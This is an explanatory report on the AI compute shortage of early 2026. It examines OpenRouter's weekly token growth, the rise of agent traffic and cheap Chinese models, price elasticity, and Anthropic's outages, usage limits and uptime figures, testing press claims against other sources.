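# The AI compute shortage of early 2026: OpenRouter's token growth and Anthropic's outages, usage limits and subscription changes

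## What was reported in April 2026, and the terms it depends on

In the first four months of 2026, several companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models began to ration it. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, lowered subscribers' usage limits at busy hours and suffered repeated outages. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped its video generator, Sora. GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, stopped taking new subscribers for its programming assistant. Investors and developers began to speak of a "compute crunch". Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A crunch would mean that demand for compute was growing faster than companies could build and power data centres.

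The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* covered these events together in late April. It reported that the number of tokens OpenRouter processed each week had quadrupled between January and March. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, and tokens are the chunks of text those models read and write. The article also reported that Anthropic had begun to throttle access at busy times in March and had then changed its subscriptions, "seemingly in a bid to curb usage". It reported that outages of Anthropic's service in April were "averaging around 30 minutes per day".

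The OpenRouter figure covers only one marketplace. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, The Economist's companion editorial, described it more loosely as "weekly token consumption", citing OpenRouter as the source, and a hasty reader could mistake that for worldwide consumption. The growth continued after March. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compared the week of 5 January with that of 16 November. The word "seemingly" shows that Anthropic's motive was The Economist's inference.

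Retellings have distorted the outage figure most. Shorter ones turned the average into "daily outages", which is a claim about how often Claude failed. An average of 30 minutes a day adds up to 15 hours over a month, which could come from a few long failures or a short one every day. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) recorded 78 minutes of disruption on 28 April alone, more than two and a half times the daily average. The Economist's own later version of the article, *Silicon ceiling* (2026), dropped the word "averaging" and referred to "outages of around 30 minutes a day".

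### Tokens, inference and agents

A token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, of English text, a rule of thumb that The Prompt Index (2026) takes from OpenAI's and Google's documentation. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF about 125,000. Companies that build on a model usually access it through an API, an interface that lets their software call the model, and pay for the tokens the model reads (input) and writes (output). Anthropic lists its API prices in dollars per million tokens.

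Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and it needs the same scarce hardware as training. In Scientific American's interview *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at a RAND centre on AI and security, explained that training runs continuously, while inference spikes when everyone is awake and using the models. A provider that lacks chips will therefore run short first at peak hours. Heim also mentioned recent reports that about 60 per cent of compute went to research and development, so the service customers get depends partly on how a company divides the chips it already has.

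A chatbot can often answer a question with one call to the model. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a code base, editing a file and running a test, and it calls the model again after each step. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on the token costs of coding agents, explains that every call receives the whole conversation so far. Token use therefore grows with both the number of calls and the amount of text each call repeats.

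Suppose, for illustration, that each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The first call reads 1,000 tokens, the second reads 2,000, and so on, so a task of n steps reads 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. Doubling the task from 20 steps to 40 raises the total from 210,000 tokens to 820,000, nearly four times as many.

Measurements support this. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents working on coding tasks used far more tokens than models that solved a coding problem in a single turn or chatted about one, largely because of the extra input. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) tested whether a file of instructions makes coding agents more efficient. Agents without the file read about 353,000 tokens per task on average and wrote about 5,700. By Anthropic's measure, the input equals about 140 web pages, and the average task took under three minutes.

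Most of that input, about 329,000 tokens, came from a cache. Prompt caching stores the processed form of earlier text so that the provider doesn't have to process it in full again. *FlowPlan* notes that caching lowers the bill but not the number of tokens. A shift from chat to agents therefore probably raises token counts more than it raises compute, which is a reason for caution with any figure that counts only tokens.

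### How demand multiplies and why supply lags

The compute needed for inference depends on the number of users multiplied by how heavily each one uses the model. In Heim's example, if ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, inference needs close to a hundred times the compute. Larger models also take more compute to serve.

In its announcement of new capacity from Amazon on 20 April 2026, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It also reported a sharp rise in use on its free and consumer plans, and conceded that this had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. Use may have grown faster than revenue, since subscribers on a fixed monthly price pay no more when they double their use.

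Heim pointed out that software companies have long been able to grow ten- or a hundredfold at short notice because they did not run into physical limits. AI providers run into those limits immediately. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to The Economist. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, also has reason to be cautious because, as Heim bluntly put it, a factory without customers that runs below 80 per cent of capacity bankrupts its owner. Data centres also need transformers, switchgear and gas turbines, and *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* gives a wait of two to five years for some of this equipment.

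Electricity is also a constraint. J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, told Angel Au-Yeung and Robbie Whelan of the Wall Street Journal that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. *AI's Computing Power Demand Exhausts Global Supply, Constraining Growth* (Low, 2026) reproduces their report, which describes a scramble for the remaining capacity.

Spending more money can shorten the wait for new computing capacity only so much. In April, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years under an agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity (the industry sizes data centres by the electrical power they draw). Anthropic expected "meaningful compute" from the agreement within three months and nearly one gigawatt by the end of the year.

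### Paying by the token and paying by the month

Customers who pay per token pay more for heavier use, while a flat-rate subscription, such as Anthropic's $20-a-month Claude Pro or its more expensive Max plan, costs the same regardless of how much the subscriber uses it. Flat prices work well for most internet services because a heavy user costs the provider little more than a light one. Heim gave the example of Google Workspace, Google's office software. With AI, ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much.

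Providers therefore cap what a flat price buys. Claude subscribers have a session limit, which covers a five-hour window, and a weekly limit. Agents strained such arrangements across the industry. When GitHub paused new sign-ups for individual plans of Copilot, its programming assistant, it said that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the price of the plan (GitHub, 2026). Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, similarly wrote that Claude subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of the outside agent tools that ran on them (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*).

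A provider in this position can also raise its prices. Heim thought the companies preferred, for the time being, to limit everyone's use. The Wall Street Journal's explanation was that they were competing fiercely for users, who could leave if prices rose.

### Timeline, January to April 2026

- **January to March:** OpenRouter's weekly tokens quadruple.
- **Mid-February:** Outages at Anthropic become common, by the Wall Street Journal's account, and some business customers start to leave.
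- **4 March:** Anthropic lowers the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, the earliest of three changes that it later blamed for poor results in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.
- **13 March:** Anthropic begins an offer, which Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) describes, that doubles five-hour usage outside the weekday peak of 5 to 11 am Pacific time. It runs to 28 March.
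- **March:** OpenAI announces the end of Sora. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and September for the API.
- **26 March:** Anthropic announces that session limits will run down faster in the weekday peak, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the next day. Also on 26 March, it ships a caching change with a bug in it.
- **Early April:** Anthropic stops subscribers from using OpenClaw, an outside agent tool, within their flat-rate limits.
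- **6 to 8 April:** Claude suffers repeated disruptions, which Jungco (2026), in *Claude AI Goes Down Again As Outages Pile Up*, followed as they happened.
- **10 April:** GitHub announces new limits for Copilot. Anthropic fixes the caching bug.
- **15 April:** Errors hit the Claude website, the API and Claude Code, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is Claude Down Now?* (2026).
- **20 April:** GitHub pauses new Copilot sign-ups, and Anthropic announces its agreement with Amazon.
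- **23 April:** Anthropic publishes its account of the three faulty changes and resets every subscriber's limits. In the same week it tests a version of the Pro plan without Claude Code on about 2 per cent of new sign-ups.
- **24 April:** Anthropic says that Google will invest $40 billion to help meet its computing needs.
- **27 April:** OpenAI announces new terms with Microsoft that let it sell its products through any cloud company. GitHub announces that Copilot will charge by token use from 1 June, a change that Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, sets out.
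- **28 April:** Claude's website goes down again, with errors on the API, from 17:34 to 18:52 UTC.

### Four explanations

Observers have offered four explanations for these events, and more than one of them can hold for the same limit or the same outage.

The world may have had too few AI chips. In a statement to Fortune, Anthropic called compute "a constraint across the entire industry", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. A month later, Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity for inference. A worldwide shortage should have left the other large providers short of compute at about the same time and raised the price of renting chips.

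Another possible explanation is that Anthropic bought too little compute. OpenAI's revenue chief called this a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo. A rival's memo is poor evidence by itself, but the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who had no such stake, also judged that Anthropic had invested the least in capacity of all the big labs (Evans 2026). Heim was more forgiving, arguing that overbuilding wastes enormous sums and that nobody can forecast exactly how much compute a company will need. If poor planning was the main cause, competitors with more chips should have been able to keep their terms generous while Anthropic cut back.

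Flat subscription prices may have encouraged more use than the fees covered. Evans thought it had always been clear that heavy users of some plans consumed more than they paid for, and Anthropic's head of growth said that usage had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its plans. Limits caused by flat pricing should affect subscribers but not customers who pay per token. It is harder to tell whether flat pricing contributed to outages, because heavy use by subscribers could also slow the service for API customers if both groups used the same chips.

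Engineering faults are the remaining possible explanation. Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code's quality to the three changes it made in March and April, and it believes the caching bug also made usage limits drain too fast. Those changes did not affect the API, so they cannot explain its outages, but other faults might. During the failure of 28 April, Anthropic reported authentication errors, which are problems checking who is making a request and can occur without a chip shortage. Engineers fixed the caching bug in about two weeks, whereas a chip shortage lasts until new chips arrive or demand falls.

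## OpenRouter's weekly token count

OpenRouter says developers buy credits, receive a key and can then call more than 500 models from over 80 providers through a single API. The company started in 2023, as Chowdhry (2026) reported in *OpenRouter*. It charges a flat fee of about 5 per cent of customers' spending, according to Asplund (2026) in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the model named in it, sends back the answer and deducts the price from the developer's credit. Several companies may run the same open-weight model (one whose maker has published its parameters), and if one fails, OpenRouter can try the next. Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026) presents this fallback as a main reason to use the service, though Menlo has invested in both OpenRouter and Anthropic. Claude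 requests can also be rerouted, and OpenRouter's example of the feature shows a Claude model available through Anthropic, Google and Amazon.

The chips that run the models therefore belong to other companies. OpenRouter's token count measures its customers' combined use of all these providers, so a rise could mean more work for a Chinese provider running a small model as easily as for Anthropic. The count also misses most of the demand that no provider could meet, because a request that every provider rejects produces no answer to count.

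### What OpenRouter counts

The public totals come from OpenRouter's ranking of models by use. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, they count input and output tokens but exclude requests that a user or app keeps private. The totals also exclude text that developers send directly to Anthropic's API and anything people type into ChatGPT or the Claude app. OpenRouter warns that models differ in how they split text into tokens and in how much they write, so the same job can produce a different count on a different model.

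OpenRouter publishes a weekly newsletter, a monthly report (October's is titled "Tokens rose 37% in October") and a feed of each day's 50 most-used models. Nearly all press reports on the subject trace back to its data, so agreement between two newspapers on a weekly total is not independent confirmation.

When OpenRouter raised $113 million in May 2026, it reported 25 trillion tokens a week, five times the 5 trillion it gave for six months earlier. But Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the total at 7.18 trillion for the week to 24 November 2025, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, put it above one trillion a day at about that time. By those figures, use grew about 3.5-fold in the six months.

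### The series from January to November 2026

The starting figure of 6.4 trillion tokens a week comes from *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (未来科技界, 2026), a Chinese weekly tally. *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026) gave 22.7 trillion for the last full week of March, up 11.2 per cent on the week before. The early September figure comes from *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the late November figure from Yicai Global.

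| Week | Tokens (trillions) | Multiple of early January |
|---|---|---|
| To 24 November 2025 | 7.18 | 1.1 |
| Early January 2026 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| To 9 February | 13 | 2.0 |
| 23 to 29 March | 22.7 | 3.5 |
| Late May | 25 | 3.9 |
| To 23 August | 93.4 | 14.6 |
| Early September | 137 | 21.4 |
| To 22 November | 210 | 32.8 |

OpenRouter's weekly token count more than tripled between early January and the end of March, rose by only about a tenth over the next two months, and then grew more than eightfold by late November. Most of the year's increase came after the period The Economist described in April.

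### Whether the count quadrupled

OpenRouter's weekly token count rose from 6.4 trillion in early January to 22.7 trillion in the last full week of March. That is 3.5 times the January figure, so "quadrupled" is a generous rounding. Quadrupling would have required 25.6 trillion, which is more than OpenRouter itself reported in late May, two months after the quarter ended.

Growth is smaller when measured from other baselines. EconoTimes described September's 137 trillion as 20 times the level at the start of the year, which implies a base of almost 6.9 trillion and 3.3-fold growth by late March. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reported that OpenRouter's October total of 790 trillion tokens was nearly 25 times January's. January's total was therefore about 32 trillion, or 7.2 trillion a week, and the late March week was a little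 over three times that weekly average.

A true fourfold rise to 22.7 trillion tokens would require a starting week below 5.7 trillion. A quiet week around New Year might have been that low, and The Economist did not state which weeks it compared. Early January was a low point in any case, since OpenRouter had handled more tokens in late November. Growth of three to three and a half times in a quarter is still very fast, with use doubling about every seven weeks.

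### Agents

OpenRouter classifies each customer's API key every month as human, mixed or agentic. Agentic keys processed 76 per cent of the 790 trillion tokens used in October 2026, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. If total use in October 2025 was similar to that in November 2025, agentic keys grew from about 2.5 trillion tokens a month to 600 trillion and accounted for around four-fifths of the platform's growth. The label applies to the whole key, so occasional chats on a key that mostly runs an agent also count as agentic.

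Agents overtook people as the largest users of tokens on OpenRouter in the middle of the quarter that The Economist described. Renascence's *AI Agents Overtake Humans as Top Token Users on OpenRouter* (2026) dates this to 6 February 2025, but the year is almost certainly a mistake for 2026, because agentic keys made up only 8 per cent of tokens in October 2025. Between 6 February and the summer, agents' use grew 14-fold and people's grew 2.8-fold.

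OpenClaw, the agent tool that lost access to Claude subscriptions in April, may account for a good part of the early surge. Li cites analysts who estimate that it used about 20 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens at its peak.

SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage* summarises a talk in which Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, described where an agent's tokens go. Before an agent does anything useful, the model has to read descriptions of its available tools and skills. On one family of leading models, about 55 per cent of requests offered the model tools, and 46 per cent of its replies ended in a tool call.

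### Cheap Chinese models

Most of the new traffic went to inexpensive models from China. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis of 53 weeks of the public data, compared the four weeks to mid-April 2026 with the same period a year earlier. Usage of Chinese laboratories' models rose from about 1 trillion tokens to 39.9 trillion, and from 15 to 52 per cent of the platform's total, which itself grew 11-fold.

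Press reports give very different figures for the Chinese share, partly because many count only the top-ranked models. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, gave 61 per cent for February. By Li's figures, Chinese models processed 9.9 trillion tokens in the last full week of March and American models 3 trillion, which gives Chinese models 77 per cent of the two combined. But 9.9 trillion was only 43 per cent of the platform's 22.7 trillion, because the comparison apparently omits everything below the leading models. The late November figures also cover only leading models. The six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent of the platform's total, and a single DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of those, nearly a third of the total.

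In the March figures, OpenRouter's total rose by about 2.3 trillion tokens in one week. Use of the leading Chinese models rose by 34 per cent, or about 2.5 trillion tokens, which is more than the whole increase, while use of the leading American models was almost flat.

The attraction was largely price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economic study of data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, found open models 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. CodeSOTA estimated average prices per million tokens of $7.78 for Anthropic, $0.42 for MiniMax and $0.31 for DeepSeek. By the late summer about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that charge less than a dollar per million input tokens, and 3.3 per cent to those that charge $5 or more, as Selland (2026) found in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*

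Much of the growth in cheap tokens from these models was probably new work that nobody would have given to an expensive model, rather than traffic taken from Claude and its American rivals. Lisk (2026) used 27 weeks of data to estimate how OpenRouter customers respond to price changes, and found little switching between open and closed models. When one group of models became 1 per cent more expensive, use of a comparable group of the same type rose by 0.126 per cent on average, while use of a group of the other type rose by 0.008 per cent.

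### Free models and tokenmaxxing

Free offers alone can move the total for a week or two. In August, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha launched on OpenRouter, free for a limited time. It processed 11.6 trillion tokens within three days, in a week when the platform's total grew by 18.1 trillion. In early September, free versions of models from MiniMax and Nvidia were in OpenRouter's top ten and together processed more than 8 trillion tokens a week.

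Paid use of OpenRouter grew 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' figures, which exclude free models. The platform's total grew about 33-fold over much the same period, so free models' share of use must have fallen.

The Economist opened its April article with another cause, "tokenmaxxing", a craze among technology workers for competing to use the most tokens. Competitors have a good reason to leave agents running on tasks of little value, and OpenRouter's count would include those tokens, but nobody has measured how many there were. According to SaaStr's account of Clark's talk, some large companies used up their annual AI budgets early because their forecasts assumed people typing into a chat box. By August, Asplund was saying that tokenmaxxing was on its way out and that developers were choosing cheaper models for easier tasks. OpenRouter's count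 kept climbing, so the growth can't have depended on the craze, even if it helped in the spring.

### Tokens, spending and compute

Between those two weeks in January and November, customers' spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold while their paid tokens rose 44-fold. The average price per token must therefore have fallen to about 17 per cent of its earlier level (7.6/44), which is the 83 per cent drop that EconoTimes reported.

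The average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models, so a drop of 83 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that any company cut its prices by that much. At CodeSOTA's estimated prices, the money that buys a million Claude tokens buys about 25 million DeepSeek tokens. A developer who switched from Claude to DeepSeek and spent the same amount would add about 24 million tokens to the count for every million Claude tokens replaced.

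Cheap tokens also tend to need less computing. The work a model does for each token depends roughly on how many of its parameters it uses, and many cheap models use only a small share of theirs. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, which ranked fourth on OpenRouter in late November, has 224 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Caching reduces the work further, and Renascence reported that 70 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter came from cached prompts. In a token count, a cached token or one from a cheap model counts the same as a new token from the largest Claude model.

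Spending is a better guide to compute than token counts, but it is still rough because it includes the provider's profit and an efficient host can serve the same tokens with fewer chips. A 44-fold rise in tokens does not necessarily mean a 44-fold rise in the need for chips.

This objection is much weaker for the first quarter of 2026, the period the fourfold claim covers. EconoTimes noted that tokens and spending had moved more closely together earlier in the year. YipitData, which tracks OpenRouter and large companies' use of models through cloud services, found that average prices had fallen only 6 per cent by the end of May.

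OpenRouter's income supports the conclusion that most of the early growth in tokens was paid demand. Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026) puts the company's annualized income at $19 million at the end of 2025. Asplund's estimate of $140 million for July, after four months of growth at 29 per cent a month, implies about $50 million in March. If OpenRouter took a constant share of customers' spending, that spending grew about 2.6-fold over the winter, while tokens grew roughly 3.5-fold.

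### The price elasticity measure

OpenRouter also publishes its customers' price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in use that goes with a 1 per cent fall in price. It was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to 16 November.

If token use Q varies with the price P as P^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity, then spending, P × Q, varies as P^(1−ε). A price cut therefore raises spending if ε is above 1 and lowers it if ε is below 1. If the average price halves, customers with an elasticity of 1 use twice as many tokens and spend the same as before. With an elasticity of 1.2, they use about 2.3 times as many and spend 15 per cent more. In OpenRouter's latest four-week comparison, paid tokens rose 39 per cent and spending did not rise, which is consistent with an elasticity of 1.

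Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, took the decline as evidence against the common AI industry argument that cheaper tokens will pay for themselves through greater use. The argument borrows from the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. Kedrosky conceded that OpenRouter is only part of the market, but considered it informative because the developers who use it are keen to try the newest models.

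The flat spending is a fact about the platform, but the elasticity figures are harder to interpret because they compare two trends without showing that one caused the other. Taken literally, an elasticity of 5.5 means that halving the price would multiply use by 45. The figure was probably that high because agents were spreading while prices barely moved, and dividing a large rise in use by a small fall in price gives a large number. The ratio was bound to come down once customers moved to cheap models in bulk and the average price dropped.

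Prices for individual models hardly changed over the period, so Lisk grouped the models by provider and used a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of price on demand. The resulting elasticity was 0.78, which implies that a price cut would reduce revenue.

A sale last summer produced a much stronger response. OpenAI discounted two of its models between 27 July and 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reported that daily use of the two models rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold, while use of a third OpenAI model, which stayed at full price, rose 1.1-fold. But the discounted models took most of their added share from other laboratories, so a discount can greatly increase one seller's traffic while total use rises only somewhat.

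Outside OpenRouter, too, spending has grown more slowly than token use. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that tokens rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold among companies tracked by Ramp, an expense-management software provider. By contrast, Anthropic's sales grew 13.6-fold in the figures it filed with regulators. Anthropic can therefore grow rapidly even during a flat month on OpenRouter.

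### How much of Claude's use passes through OpenRouter

OpenRouter is small compared with the companies whose models it resells. In late 2025 it handled a little over one trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API averaged 8.6 trillion, not counting ChatGPT. Clark put OpenRouter's 28 trillion tokens a week at roughly 1 per cent of the world's inference. In May, Menlo Ventures estimated OpenRouter's volume at 20 to 40 per cent of OpenAI's, which is difficult to reconcile with Clark's figure.

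By a rough estimate, OpenRouter's customers supplied about 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in April 2026. CodeSOTA counted 9.44 trillion tokens for Anthropic's models on OpenRouter in the four weeks to mid-April. At $7.78 per million tokens, that is about $73 million, or some $950 million over a year, while Anthropic's run-rate revenue that month was above $30 billion. The estimate is probably too high, because CodeSOTA used catalogue prices and agents pay less for cached text.

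The other estimate starts from OpenRouter's 5 per cent fee. Fee income of $50 million a year implies that customers spend about $1 billion a year. CodeSOTA put Anthropic's share of spending at 45.8 per cent, which would be $460 million, or 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Some of that money went to Amazon and Google for running Claude on their own services.

This traffic was too small to have overloaded Anthropic, and its timing doesn't match Claude's problems either. Anthropic's tokens on OpenRouter grew 5.5-fold in the year to mid-April, half as fast as the platform, and its share fell from about 25 per cent to 12. In the last week of March, when OpenRouter's total rose by 11 per cent, the leading models from Anthropic and Google lost traffic. The outages that The Economist described happened in April, during the flattest part of the series.

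The count is more useful as evidence of changes in how people used AI. It shows that agents spread in the weeks around February 2026, and this change was not specific to OpenRouter. Anthropic sold one of the most popular coding agents and probably saw the same shift in its own traffic. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April, which is much stronger evidence of demand for Claude than OpenRouter's data. The subscribers whose limits Anthropic tightened in March mostly used its own apps and Claude Code, and OpenRouter's count did not include their tokens.

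## Claude's outages

Anthropic logs its failures on a public status page. Each entry, called an incident, lists the affected products and includes short updates from staff as they investigate, fix the fault and close the entry. The products include claude.ai (the chat website), the API, Claude Code, the console where developers manage their accounts, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Many incidents concern a single model, such as Opus (large), Sonnet (medium) or Haiku (small), because one model can fail while the others keep working.

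### The record from February to April

IsDown's *Claude Outage History* (2026) counted 183 outages from October 2025 to early April 2026, or about one a day. IsDown gathers reports from companies' status pages and counts partial failures as outages.

Claude's faults in late February and early March varied widely. On 24 February, Sonnet 4.6 returned errors for just over an hour. According to IsDown, the desktop app failed to open for some users for 7.6 hours the next day, until Anthropic released a new version. On 2 March, errors spread across claude.ai, Cowork, the console and Claude Code for about seven hours. Anthropic also logged 75 minutes of errors on Opus 4.6 that afternoon, which affected the API.

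The end of March was worse. *Incident History* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's log, lists ten incidents between 26 March and the morning of 1 April. Four of them began on 31 March, including one in which many requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 timed out over a 12-hour period.

Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which also draws on the status page, counted 49 incidents in all of April. The table lists 16 of them, with how long each incident stayed open or, where Anthropic reported it, how long users were affected.

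| Date | What failed | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Opus 4.6 | 1 h 34 min | Pingoru |
| 8 April | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 hours | IsDown |
| 10 April | Every model except Opus 4.6 | 21 min | IsDown |
| 13 April | Logging in to claude.ai and Claude Code | About 1 hour | IsDown |
| 14 April | Usage and analytics reports in the API | 5.9 hours | IsDown |
| 15 April | claude.ai, console, API, Claude Code | 2 h 49 min | TechRadar |
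| 16 April | Opus 4.6 | 52 min | IsDown |
| 19 April | Opus 4.6 | 1 h 16 min | Anthropic |
| 20 April | Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 hours | IsDown |
| 23 April | Opus 4.7 | 12 min | Anthropic |
| 23 April | Sonnet 4.6 | 40 min | IsDown |
| 24 April | Opus 4.7 | 52 min | IsDown |
| 25 April | Opus 4.7 | 3 h 14 min | Pingoru |
| 28 April | Sonnet 4.5, API only | 17 min | Anthropic |
| 28 April | All products | 78 min | Anthropic |
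| 28 April | Opus 4.7 | 8 min | Anthropic |

There were 49 incidents in 30 days, more than one and a half a day, so "daily" is fair as an average but not literally accurate for the whole period. Incidents came in bunches, with three on 28 April, and even in the bad week at the end of March none began on the 30th. The table and the disruptions that Jungco followed from 6 to 8 April together cover 15 different days of the month.

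In the phrase "daily outages", "outages" is more misleading than "daily". Most entries describe a higher error rate on one model, which users could often avoid by switching to another. Of the incidents in the table, only those on 13, 15 and 28 April kept large numbers of people out of claude.ai altogether.

### 15 April and 28 April

Anthropic first reported errors on claude.ai, the API and Claude Code at 14:53 UTC on 15 April, according to its *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026). Ten minutes later it had found the problem and was putting in a fix. At 15:20 it announced that the API had fully recovered as of 8:01 am Pacific time, or 15:01 UTC (the message wrongly gives 16:01). People already logged in to Claude Code could keep working, but nobody else could log in.

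Claude.ai then got worse, and at 15:40 Anthropic reported that the website and the console were down. Logins were stabilising by 16:29, and Anthropic closed the incident at 17:42, nearly three hours after the first notice.

TechRadar's *Claude was down* (2026) described the outage as users experienced it. The website loaded and accepted questions, then displayed a message that the service was temporarily busy. The owner of an unused free account saw a message that the day's allowance had run out. A paying subscriber couldn't log in because the site failed at the emailed verification code step. Messages kept failing for a while after logins returned, and paid accounts recovered before free ones.

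The API had recovered before the website went down completely. Both run the same models, so Anthropic evidently had working models and chips, and the fault was probably in the website's systems for logging people in and tracking their use. A shortage of chips wouldn't stop a verification code from working, though it would explain the "busy" messages if Anthropic was keeping scarce capacity for API customers.

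The main failure of 28 April was shorter but wider, affecting all six products on Anthropic's status page, including the separate version of Claude for governments. Errors began at 17:34 UTC, and Anthropic posted its first notice seven minutes later. It had identified the problem by 17:51, but service didn't return to normal until 18:52. Anthropic closed the incident at 19:15, about an hour and a half after the first notice. It didn't say what caused the failure.

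Claude had errors for 103 minutes that day, including the two smaller incidents. Customers who used neither Sonnet 4.5 nor Opus 4.7 would have noticed only the 78 minutes in the middle.

### What an uptime percentage means

Uptime is the share of a period in which a service was working:

uptime = 1 − (time lost ÷ length of the period)

Anthropic's status page showed an uptime of 98.95 per cent for the API over the 90 days to 8 April. The remaining 1.05 per cent is 22.7 hours, or an average of 15 minutes of downtime a day. The Economist's average of 30 minutes a day corresponds to an uptime of about 97.9 per cent.

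One figure is twice the other, but both could be right, partly because Claude's products fail separately. Remote OpenClaw's *Is Claude down?* (2026) noted that on 16 April the status page listed 90-day uptime of 98.73 per cent for claude.ai, 98.94 per cent for the API and 99.11 per cent for Claude Code. These percentages correspond to 27.4, 22.9 and 19.2 hours of downtime.

Uptime figures also depend on the period they cover. A 90-day average dilutes one bad month with two better ones, and it can rise because old failures drop out of the window. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the API's uptime at about 99.05 per cent over the 90 days to late April, slightly higher than the 90-day figure on 16 April. The API must therefore have had less downtime in the days after 16 April than in the January days they replaced.

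Partial failures cause the largest differences. On 24 April, an incident with errors on Opus 4.7 stayed open for 52 minutes, but the errors came in three bursts of four or five minutes each, at most 15 minutes in total. The incident of 25 April stayed open for over three hours, although Anthropic had a fix in place after 14 minutes. The incident of 14 April lasted nearly six hours but affected only the part of the API that reports on a customer's own usage. Measuring downtime therefore requires deciding whether to count each of these incidents, and for how long.

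An extreme case came in June, when Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for more than 18 days. It logged the suspension as an incident, so Pingoru found an incident open for 371 of June's 720 hours. But on 26 August Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36 per cent uptime for claude.ai over a 90-day period that included the whole suspension. That equals less than 14 hours of downtime, so Anthropic can't have counted the suspension as downtime.

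Pingoru recorded 44 hours in April with at least one incident of any kind open, or 88 minutes a day. The Economist's figure of 30 minutes a day lies between that and the 15 to 18 minutes implied by Anthropic's 90-day figures for the API and claude.ai. For The Economist's figure to be right by Anthropic's way of counting, April would have to have been much worse than the weeks around it. On 10 June Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82 per cent uptime for claude.ai, which means 25.5 hours lost since mid-March, and 30 minutes a day in April would account for 15 of those hours. May had nearly as many incidents as April and more hours with one open, so 30 minutes is probably somewhat high by the official measure, though it is reasonable if partial failures get more weight.

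### Ookla's study of complaints

Downdetector, a website owned by the network-testing company Ookla, collects reports from users who have trouble with a service, whereas status pages depend on what a company chooses to report. Ookla analysed 3.72 million user reports from the United States, made between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. The study covered ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure.

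Ookla defined a disruption day as one on which a service drew more than ten times its median daily count of reports for the whole period. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four AI services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so by this measure it was disrupted on 43 per cent of the days in that quarter. Gemini had seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

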